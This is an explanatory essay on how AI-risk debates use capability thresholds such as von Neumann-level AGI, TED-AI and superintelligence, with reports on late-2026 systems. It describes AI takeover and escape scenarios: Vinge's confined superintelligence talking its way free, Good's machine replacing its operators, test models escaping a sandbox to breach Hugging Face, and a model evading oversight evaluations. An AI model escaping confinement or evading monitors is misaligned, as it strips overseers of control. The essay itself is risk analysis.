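# Von Neumann-level AGI and superintelligence as thresholds in debates about AI risk

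## Why debates about AI risk turn on levels of capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at about the human level. Superintelligence is general AI that is far better than the best humans, or than large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who argue about whether AI endangers humanity often have different systems in mind, even when they agree that AGI is dangerous. Some picture a system as able as the best human researchers, usually citing John von Neumann (1903–1957), the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computer design. Others picture a system that no human organisation could match.

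Two early warnings about AI concern different levels of capability. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten human existence, and that machines "merely as clever as human beings" would already have enormous advantages in competition with people. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years in the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" for the masters that led to the prisoner's release. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner take about five minutes for the masters. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes both passages in a timeline of early arguments.

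Moravec and Vinge both consider the machines dangerous but agree on little else. Moravec describes people losing a competition with machines, which can start once machines match human abilities and requires no escape or secret plan. The danger for Vinge is that a machine breaks out of human control, which it could do only if it were far more capable than its keepers. Stronger confinement would not help against Moravec's machines, because nobody has confined them, and Vinge thought it would fail against a superintelligence. Moravec did not favour holding back, because he thought a fast-growing culture had the best chance of surviving viruses and asteroids.

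The prisoner in Vinge's illustration, though, is an ordinary person who thinks fast, and people disagree about whether such speed turns a human-level mind into a superintelligence.

### The basic terms

Neither man used the term "AGI", which came later. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, in a paper on automated arms production and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone noticed. In 2001 a group of researchers wanted a book title that would distinguish their ambition from the chess programs and spam filters then called AI. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". A few years later, Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used the term first. This account comes from Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026).

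The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) describes the range of tasks a system can do, without specifying how well it must do them. Musser illustrates the difference in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. He thinks AGI arrived with those early language models. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made the term popular, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

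*Human-level AI* covers any general AI whose individual instances fall within the human range, from the median person to the best experts. *Von Neumann-level AGI* is at the top of that range. *Superintelligence* is well beyond it; *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) informally describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from about human level to superintelligence, and estimates of its length range from months to decades.

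An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. A *takeover* happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A misaligned system also needs power to take over, and even a badly misaligned one may be too weak to threaten anyone outside the laboratory. A perfectly obedient system can still do great harm if its owner is malicious.

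Loose wording has long confused this debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) attributes part of the public disagreement to the word "AI". Researchers use it both for present-day techniques and as shorthand for AGI, so listeners mistake worries about AGI for worries about existing software. The article also says that people confuse how severe a risk is with how soon it will come. Comparing von Neumann-level AGI with superintelligence invites this confusion, because the more powerful machine is also likely to come later.

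### The parts of a threat model

A *threat model* describes who or what causes a harm, how, with which abilities, and what could stop it. For example, in computer security, OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a "critical" level for cyberattack skills. A model reaches that level when it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

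In one threat model, a criminal or a hostile state uses AI to break into systems through unpatched flaws. This requires the ability that the "critical" level describes. As a defence, OpenAI delayed the release to do more safety testing and limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers.

A list of trusted customers offers no protection when a model causes harm without any customer's involvement. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models that were still in testing escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sandboxes and monitoring are the defences that matter against a model inside the laboratory, and they can weaken as models improve. Axios reports that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, and that OpenAI called the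 decline serious.

The required abilities are the part of a threat model that involves levels of capability. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which some consequence, such as a danger or a duty to act, is said to begin. In Moravec's threat model the required ability is parity with people, and in Vinge's it is the ability to outthink one's jailers by a wide margin. Two people who agree about the actor, the means and every forecast of technical progress could still put the start of the danger years apart because they disagree about the required abilities.

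How capable an AI must be to cause harm also depends on the defences it faces. OpenAI's definition of "critical" refers to well-protected systems, but a weaker model would be enough against badly protected ones. So any claim that some level of AI is dangerous includes an assumption, often unstated, about how well the rest of the world has prepared.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that machines will first reach human level and then go far past it is older than the term AGI. In lectures in 1949, von Neumann described a critical size above which automata could build automata more complex than themselves, in a process that might become "explosive". Two years later, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long and to take control at some stage.

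The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the idea its lasting form. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" would cost a small percentage more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, science would advance faster than ever before. Good guessed a date of 1978 and a cost of 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

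Three years later, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine is better at it than any person. Since people designed the first such machine, it should be able to design something better than itself, and its successor can repeat the step. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

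Good's premises do not justify his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because they don't specify how large each improvement would be or how long each round would take. The premises would still hold if each round brought a smaller gain than the last and progress levelled off. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that modern versions of the argument rely on a strong assumption that growth keeps accelerating, whereas frictions in finite systems usually produce an S-shaped curve.

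Good placed the start of the intelligence explosion at two different levels. In 1962 he said it would begin with a machine equal to an educated Newton, which is roughly what people now mean by von Neumann-level AGI. In 1965 he said it would begin with a machine far beyond any human. He didn't need to distinguish the two carefully because he thought they were close together. When the computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since human brains were easier to make by the usual method, Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent "at double the cost". If Good was right, it hardly matters which of the two machines a warning is about, but it matters a great deal if the second step takes decades or needs discoveries that the first machine cannot make.

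Good also saw the control problem. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1970 he explained that an off switch would not guarantee control, because the machine could recommend its own operators and good pay for them, then later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

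Later writers adopted the two steps as a standard idea. Shanahan (2012), for instance, discusses "AI+", a hypothetical AI far more sophisticated than the human-level AI that built it or turned into it.

### The claims of September 2026 that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

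Neither man gave a test. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that people have their own rather blurry definitions, and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman relied on an OpenAI phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans", which is hardly a test either. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the phrase refers to and what the systems are supposed to be smarter at.

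According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang in March whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's September post did not mention that benchmark.

Other definitions of AGI set different thresholds, with different consequences for risk. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that can do most of the work people are paid for better than people do it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% on tests adapted from human psychology. A system that met the charter's definition would already be winning the competition Moravec described, but one that met only Agüera y Arcas's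 standard, general ability with language, might endanger nobody. None of these definitions implies an advantage close to the million-fold one in Vinge's example.

The AGI Society, a research body, responded with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. No empirical test is generally accepted. Astra's scores vary widely, from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also includes a list of ten tasks by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

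The result that came closest to supporting the claims was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, but its score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. Anyone who sets a capability threshold therefore has to say whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with the best available harness. Including the harness seems safer for assessing risk, since an attacker would use the better one.

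Reliability raises a similar difficulty. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. A 50% success rate is enough for a burglar who can try a hundred doors, but too low for a forty-step plan that a single failure would expose.

AGI Society cautions that OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came by the company's account from an internal model stronger than Astra, while Astra formalised and verified the proof. The solution is therefore little evidence of whether Astra is AGI. It also means the most capable system in existence may be one the public cannot use, and a threat model in which the AI itself is the actor has to start from that system.

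The word "AGI" has lost most of its practical importance. Reaching AGI used to trigger certain terms in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but a fixed date has replaced that trigger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now calls it an "irrelevant marketing term". On the day that Huang announced AGI and promised that 400,000 more Nvidia chips were coming online, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

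## What von Neumann-level means

By the age of thirty, John von Neumann had given both set theory and quantum mechanics new axiomatic foundations. He also worked on game theory and computer architecture, and later helped design the plutonium bomb and run the first computer weather forecasts. His name became a marker in debates about AI because he did original work in so many unrelated fields with one human brain running on about 20 watts. His example shows that this level of ability is physically possible, so people can discuss a machine that matches it without assuming anything about minds beyond the human range.

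The phrase comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he asked how much computing power it would take to run "a human-level (more specifically, John von Neumann level) AGI", meaning a system that could invent new science and technology as well as von Neumann did. He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough to run it at human speed.

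The estimate starts from the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds, for a total of 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second. Byrnes counted each signal as one arithmetic operation and took 10^14 operations per second as a conservative upper limit, which is about what the PC's graphics card can do. One commenter thought it would take a hundred such cards, because a single card cannot fetch data from memory fast enough.

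For AGI at parity with humans, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was about 3,000 times higher, at 3 × 10^17 operations per second. Byrnes suspected that part of the gap came from the definition, since the Metaculus question set a much lower bar than matching von Neumann. He thought the lower bar could call for more computation because an enormous language model might pass the Metaculus test by brute force, whereas he was quite confident that a von Neumann-level system would need important new ideas. He also found it plausible that a system could pass the test and still be a whole paradigm away from any AI that posed a direct threat to human existence.

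The brain calculation gives the same answer for a machine of median ability, because the median person's brain is about the same size as von Neumann's. Good's guess about the cost of a "baby Newton" rested on a similar assumption. If Byrnes and Good are right, anyone who can build a machine of median ability can very nearly build a von Neumann-level one. But this applies to machines that work like brains. For machines that work differently, going from median to von Neumann-level ability could be much harder or much easier.

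### The levels within the human range

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI as AI that matches the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. The median person cannot do scientific research, so a system that barely met this definition and had no unusual strengths could not do it either. Warnings about AI that invents weapons or designs its own successors must therefore be about more capable systems.

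In April 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute named a higher level, "STEM-level AGI", in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He chose the term because he accepted that GPT-4 might already count as AGI on some definitions. He had in mind the general faculty that lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, although evolution never selected for either. One sign of it would be a system that matches smart human performance across all the scientific work people do in at least one hard science. This is a demanding standard, because the work includes choosing a problem worth solving and noticing when an instrument has gone wrong.

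Bensinger uses smart scientists as his comparison, and von Neumann was far more capable than most of them. A system equal to an ordinary researcher can do what most scientists spend their careers doing, such as extending a known method or running the next experiment in a series. One equal to the best researcher can also start a new field, as von Neumann did in 1928 when he proved the theorem that underlies much of game theory.

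How much that difference matters depends on whether more time can make up for it. If other people would have reached all of von Neumann's results within a few decades, and he only got there sooner and with less earlier work to build on, then a machine of ordinary research ability could match him by thinking for longer or faster. But some ideas may require holding more in mind at once than an ordinary researcher can, and extra time would not help with those. History is weak evidence either way, because it records only the ideas that somebody had.

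The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the name top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) for a system that can match or beat the leading human experts in virtually every kind of mental work. This level differs from von Neumann's mainly in breadth. Von Neumann worked in many fields, but he was not a virologist or a trial lawyer. A TED-AI would match the best virologist, the best trial lawyer and the best mathematician. Even if it did not beat the best human at anything, its combined abilities would be far outside the human range. Genewein and colleagues write that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

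Bensinger argues that having expertise in all the sciences at once is far more powerful than the sum of what each contributes. A team that wants to build a new kind of virus detector needs a virologist, an optical engineer and a statistician, who lose time and detail explaining their work to one another. One TED-AI would know what all of them know, whereas a machine copy of von Neumann would still have to learn the virology, though presumably it would learn quickly.

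None of these levels describes a system's character. Bensinger expects AI developers to produce systems whose plans look more like random samples from all the plans that would work than like the plans of "a civilization of human von Neumanns". Von Neumann had human loyalties and needs, and he depended on other people for food and company. A von Neumann-level AGI would match his scientific ability but might share none of these other traits.

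### Whether AGI needs to match a genius

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that AGI doesn't need to match von Neumann. The commenter argued that "AGI" should refer to anything that can turn computing power into research progress without human help. An IQ of 130 to 150 would be enough, the commenter thought, because a machine could think much faster than a person and so do far more research in the same time. On the usual IQ scale, about one person in 44 scores 130 or higher, and about one in 2,300 scores 150 or higher, which is still millions of people worldwide.

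The reader also suggested that AI might stay at that level for a while because language models, which learn from human writing, might find no easy way past human level. They might also choose to stop there, since a smarter successor could have goals they did not want. They could still do enough research to rebuild industry with nanotechnology before any of them matched von Neumann.

A second commenter doubted this, replying that many living people are already close to von Neumann's level, so it is hard to believe that less able machines would manage so much more. The commenter added that if the machines succeeded through numbers, the collective would already be more intelligent than von Neumann, and probably than large groups of humans. The first reader answered that the argument relied on speed rather than numbers, and that even AIs able to build something far smarter would need a motive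 to do it.

The reply exposes a real gap. A machine with an IQ of 140 that could do centuries of research in a few years would be superhuman in some way, and calling it less than a genius hides that. Whether speed and numbers can achieve this is a separate question, but the first reader is right that an intelligence explosion could begin without a genius. Someone trying to date its start should look for research that runs without people. That is harder to test for than von Neumann's level, because it depends on the price and supply of chips as well as on the system. An unchanged model could cross the threshold because computing became cheaper.

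Byrnes instead used his marker to consider what a careless or malicious person could do with an AGI on a home computer. He thought that one or a few systems able to do science at von Neumann's level could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic. For that purpose, the relevant measure is the ability of a single copy, even if better machines exist elsewhere.

### The systems of late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code and announced the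 next day that every step was valid. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP three days after Alpöge's announcement. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the 1970s.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, a famous set with a $1 million prize for each, would be solved by the end of the year.

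The Riemann proof is hard to use as evidence about Claude alone because it is a joint result. Alpöge wrote that he had found it "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports his account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody knows what either would have achieved without the other. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are better evidence of what the models can do.

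No one can yet read the Riemann proof. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge tried to produce a version for humans, gave up after more than 250,000 pages and called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". Von Neumann's axioms for quantum mechanics, by contrast, mattered because other people could use them in their own reasoning. Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may well contain one, but Williams reports that its length and rough state make it impossible to tell yet.

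Still, the result counts against part of Byrnes's view. He thought that humans' main advantage over AI was their ability to work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, and that language models would probably need important new ideas to reach von Neumann's level. Claude, a language model, supplied a crucial step in a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years.

The same generation of systems does much worse at ordinary technical work. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Outside computing,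 researchers use AI heavily, but it helped less with laboratory experiments in a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

The 88% figure is easy to over-read because it does not distinguish between humans who steer a code change to fix a mistake and those who do so to supply a preference the system could not have known. Brilliant engineers also take direction about what to build, and von Neumann wrote his book on game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. OpenAI's numbers are harder to dismiss because they count tasks that the agents failed to finish.

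AI that needs this much help can still greatly speed up research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. So these systems already turn computing power into research progress, as the commenter on Byrnes's post required, but they do it alongside people.

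The best systems of late 2026 are better than von Neumann at proving theorems, but less reliable than a competent employee at completing half a day's research without help. They are not TED-AI, because they fail three-quarters of the hard tasks in a field, and top experts in that field do not. They also do not meet Bensinger's standard of doing all the work in a science. Saying that they are at von Neumann's level on average would misdescribe both their mathematics and their engineering.

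### Ranking minds on one scale

Many writers use the word "jaggedness" for this mix of superhuman skill at some tasks and subhuman skill at others. People's abilities are uneven too, but much less so. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a single IQ score is informative about a person. Someone who hears that a stranger invented game theory can safely guess that the stranger could also learn to fix a computer program, but the same guess about an AI is much less safe. As a marker for machines, an "IQ of 130 to 150" has the same weakness, because it assumes that a machine that is good at some mental tasks will be good at others.

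People who chose the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign made that assumption. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams suggests instead that the intelligence that solved the problem may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. The failures at OpenAI and the slower gains in laboratories fit Williams's suggestion better. But a system could be dangerous without such practical skills, and Yudkowsky's warning would hold if strong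 abstract reasoning were the hard part to build and the other abilities were easy to add.

Genewein and colleagues put all minds on one mathematical scale using the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle set. The score of an agent π is Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over all such tasks μ, V is the reward the agent can expect on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more, so a task that takes ten more bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight.

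The score ranks any two agents, but it weights tasks by their simplicity rather than their importance to people. A system could raise its score by solving a vast number of simple puzzles without learning anything about viruses. Genewein and colleagues mention that one could restrict the list to tasks of current and future human interest, but then whoever draws up the list decides the ranking. For example, Claude ranks above von Neumann on a list of mathematical problems, but may rank below a new graduate on a list of half-day engineering jobs.

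The human side of the comparison also changes. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, and use today's humans as their standard for AGI. Von Neumann with a blackboard in 1945 would be easier to match than von Neumann with modern software. If his tools can include Claude, the standard rises with every new model, and no AI working alone is guaranteed to meet it.

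An AI with uneven abilities also may not reach the levels in order. It matches the median person on most tasks only once many of its weaker abilities reach that level, and by then its strongest may far exceed anyone's. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI, by their definition, to be superhuman at many tasks already. It could surpass von Neumann in most sciences before it matched the median person at running a household.

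Weak spots can also disappear quickly. Bensinger cites Go to show how briefly a system may stay within the human range. Within a year, AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest. Mathematics followed a similar course in 2026. According to Williams, OpenAI's first solution of a somewhat famous problem, a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, came exactly six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In both subjects, a computer can check an answer at once, so a system can practise millions of times without the delays of biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

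## What counts as superintelligence

Von Neumann is not a useful benchmark for machines whose abilities exceed the human range. A definition of superintelligence has to specify whom the system outperforms, by how much and at how many tasks. Some writers compare the system with the best living person and others with an entire research field, so one writer could say superintelligence had arrived years before another saw any sign of it.

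### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on, such as networked computers or cultured brain tissue.

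Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book, gives a more everyday example. If someone steals chewing gum from the American retailer Target, an employee can react at once, but any thinking the company as a whole did about such thefts happened months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures.

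Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), describes three forms. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind does, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, so it might prefer to work in a virtual one. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. It improves when it gains members or organises them better. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

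Bostrom's 1998 definition required a machine to outperform the best human brains and did not compare it with organisations. A collective superintelligence has to outperform the best cognitive systems that now exist, which presumably include large companies and the scientific community. This standard is much higher than the 1998 one, and it means Bostrom doesn't have to call any present-day company a superintelligence.

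Each form suits different tasks. In the guide's example, a person who thought and acted ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one person would. A collective does best on tasks that can be split into parts, and it loses time to communication. Bostrom thought these differences would matter less in the long run, because a superintelligence of any form could eventually build the others.

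Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to define. In principle, a person with enough paper and time could compute anything a machine can by working through the program by hand. But at one operation per second, reproducing one second of work by the gaming PC that Byrnes had in mind would take about three million years, and the person might understand none of it. The definition therefore needs the words "in practice."

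### Better than every human at almost every mental task

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call AI superintelligent once it is better than every human at almost every mental task. Like Bostrom in 1998, they compare the machine with individual people, but they don't require it to be much better.

Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, divides mental work into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. The stock market predicts share prices better than nearly any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate better than anyone, but each does so in one narrow domain. Excellent predictors with the same information will largely agree, because there is only one reality to check their predictions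 against, but excellent steerers may have opposite aims, like generals on either side of a war.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition assumes the book's conclusion. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict the length of a commute without driving the car.

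Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very good prediction itself requires steering. A physicist who wants better predictions has to plan an experiment, and change the plan if the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets. This is a good reason to think that a strong predictor must be able to plan, but a much weaker one to think that it would pursue its own aims outside the laboratory. Reason's objection therefore holds against anyone who tries to derive the danger from the definition alone. The definition still works as a measure of ability, because planning is a mental task and a system could be better at it than any human without having aims of its own.

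*The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a higher threshold, defining superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Military capacity depends on weapons and factories as well as intelligence, so a brilliant system confined to a data centre might not qualify.

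Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, has a scale for performance in a single domain. A *weakly superhuman* system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. A *strongly superhuman* system beats all humans by a significant margin. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain except those where it already performs perfectly. This exception is needed for games like noughts and crosses, in which a careful child can always force a draw.

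### Twice the gap between the best and the median

Words like "much" and "significant" leave the size of the margin open. The AI Futures Project tried to define the margin by using the differences between people as a unit. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) required an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be "2x better" relative to the best human professional than the best professional is relative to the median one, at every cognitive task. The group's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) has clearer wording and requires an ASI, in virtually every kind of mental work, to be twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

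On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios. Suppose that the best person in a field is 10 times as good as the median professional. That gap is one tenfold step. An ASI is two more tenfold steps up, so it is 100 times as good as the best person and 1,000 times as good as the median. In general:

ASI ÷ best = (best ÷ median)²

The threshold is therefore highest in fields where people differ most. If the best person is only twice as good as the median, an ASI needs to be four times as good as the best.

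The April 2025 text also has a different formula for the superintelligent AI researcher, a milestone on the way to ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland required the AI's lead over the top researcher to be "2 doublings more" than the top researcher's lead over the median. This usually gives a different result from doubling the gap on a logarithmic scale, although they presented the two as equivalent. If the top researcher is ten times as good as the median, the gap is about 3.3 doublings. Adding two gives 5.3 doublings, or 40 times the best, whereas doubling the gap gives 6.6 doublings, or 100 times the best. The two formulas agree only when the top researcher is four times as good as the median.

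In everyday language, "twice the gap" can be read in at least two more ways. The table shows how many times better than the best human an ASI would have to be under each reading.

| Reading | Best is 2× the median | Best is 4× the median | Best is 10× the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the plain difference | 2× | 2.5× | 2.8× |
| Twice the ratio | 4× | 8× | 20× |
| Two doublings more | 8× | 16× | 40× |
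| Twice the gap on a logarithmic scale | 4× | 16× | 100× |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed the scale to standard deviations, which measure distance from the middle of a bell curve. Its forecasters imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from the same population, as if from parallel Earths, and ask how rare a person with the AI's ability would be. If the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve, this method gives the same answer as the logarithmic calculation.

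The results are extreme and depend heavily on the size of the field. The best of a thousand people is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so an ASI would be at 9.3, a level that about one person in 10^20 would reach. In a field of a million people, the best is at about 4.8 and an ASI would be at 14.3, which fewer than one person in 10^45 would reach. To keep the threshold from changing with the number of people in a profession, the forecasters use one imaginary workforce for every task, in which everyone who took the SATs, the American college entrance tests, has trained for that task.

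Some tasks also have a maximum score. If the best proofreader catches 99 errors out of 100, no system can catch a hundred times as many. The calculation works only if one counts missed errors instead. The median proofreader might miss 10 in 100, the best 1 in 100, and an ASI 1 in 10,000. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to choose a unit for every task, and that choice can change whether a system qualifies as an ASI.

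The two versions also differ on speed and number of copies. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland described an ASI as roughly a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) for every cognitive task. Their SAR had to work 30 times faster than the best human and run in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers, so their ASI combined all three of Bostrom's forms. The December version sets no multiples for speed or copies. It gives the ASI the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and defines "virtually all" by requiring it to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at the superhuman level.

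### Google DeepMind's comparison with whole research fields

Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually all tasks. Such a group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts have ten years to work on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010, and the ASI takes a tenth of that time or less. If the group has 30,000 experts, the ASI outperforms 300,000 years of expert work in a single year.

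The group can include anyone alive and choose its own size, so if one brilliant person would do better alone, the machine has to outperform that person. Genewein and colleagues also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, and they set the bar high partly to avoid distinguishing individuals from collectives.

Without the date in the definition, no system could ever count as superintelligent, because a group with unlimited time and the latest technology could build a superintelligence of its own and give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues judge that experts starting from 2010 could not build an ASI within ten years. The actual decade gives this judgment some support, since it ended with GPT-3 and not an ASI, though the world's AI researchers were neither well coordinated nor working on one problem.

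They also considered a definition that needs no date, under which a system would be an ASI if it did equally well alone and with the help of a large group of people. This could put the bar much higher, since people working with AI may outperform AI alone for a long time. They rejected the definition partly because it could lead people to conclude wrongly that humans would be obsolete. Even if people could not improve the machine's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it toward results they found worthwhile.

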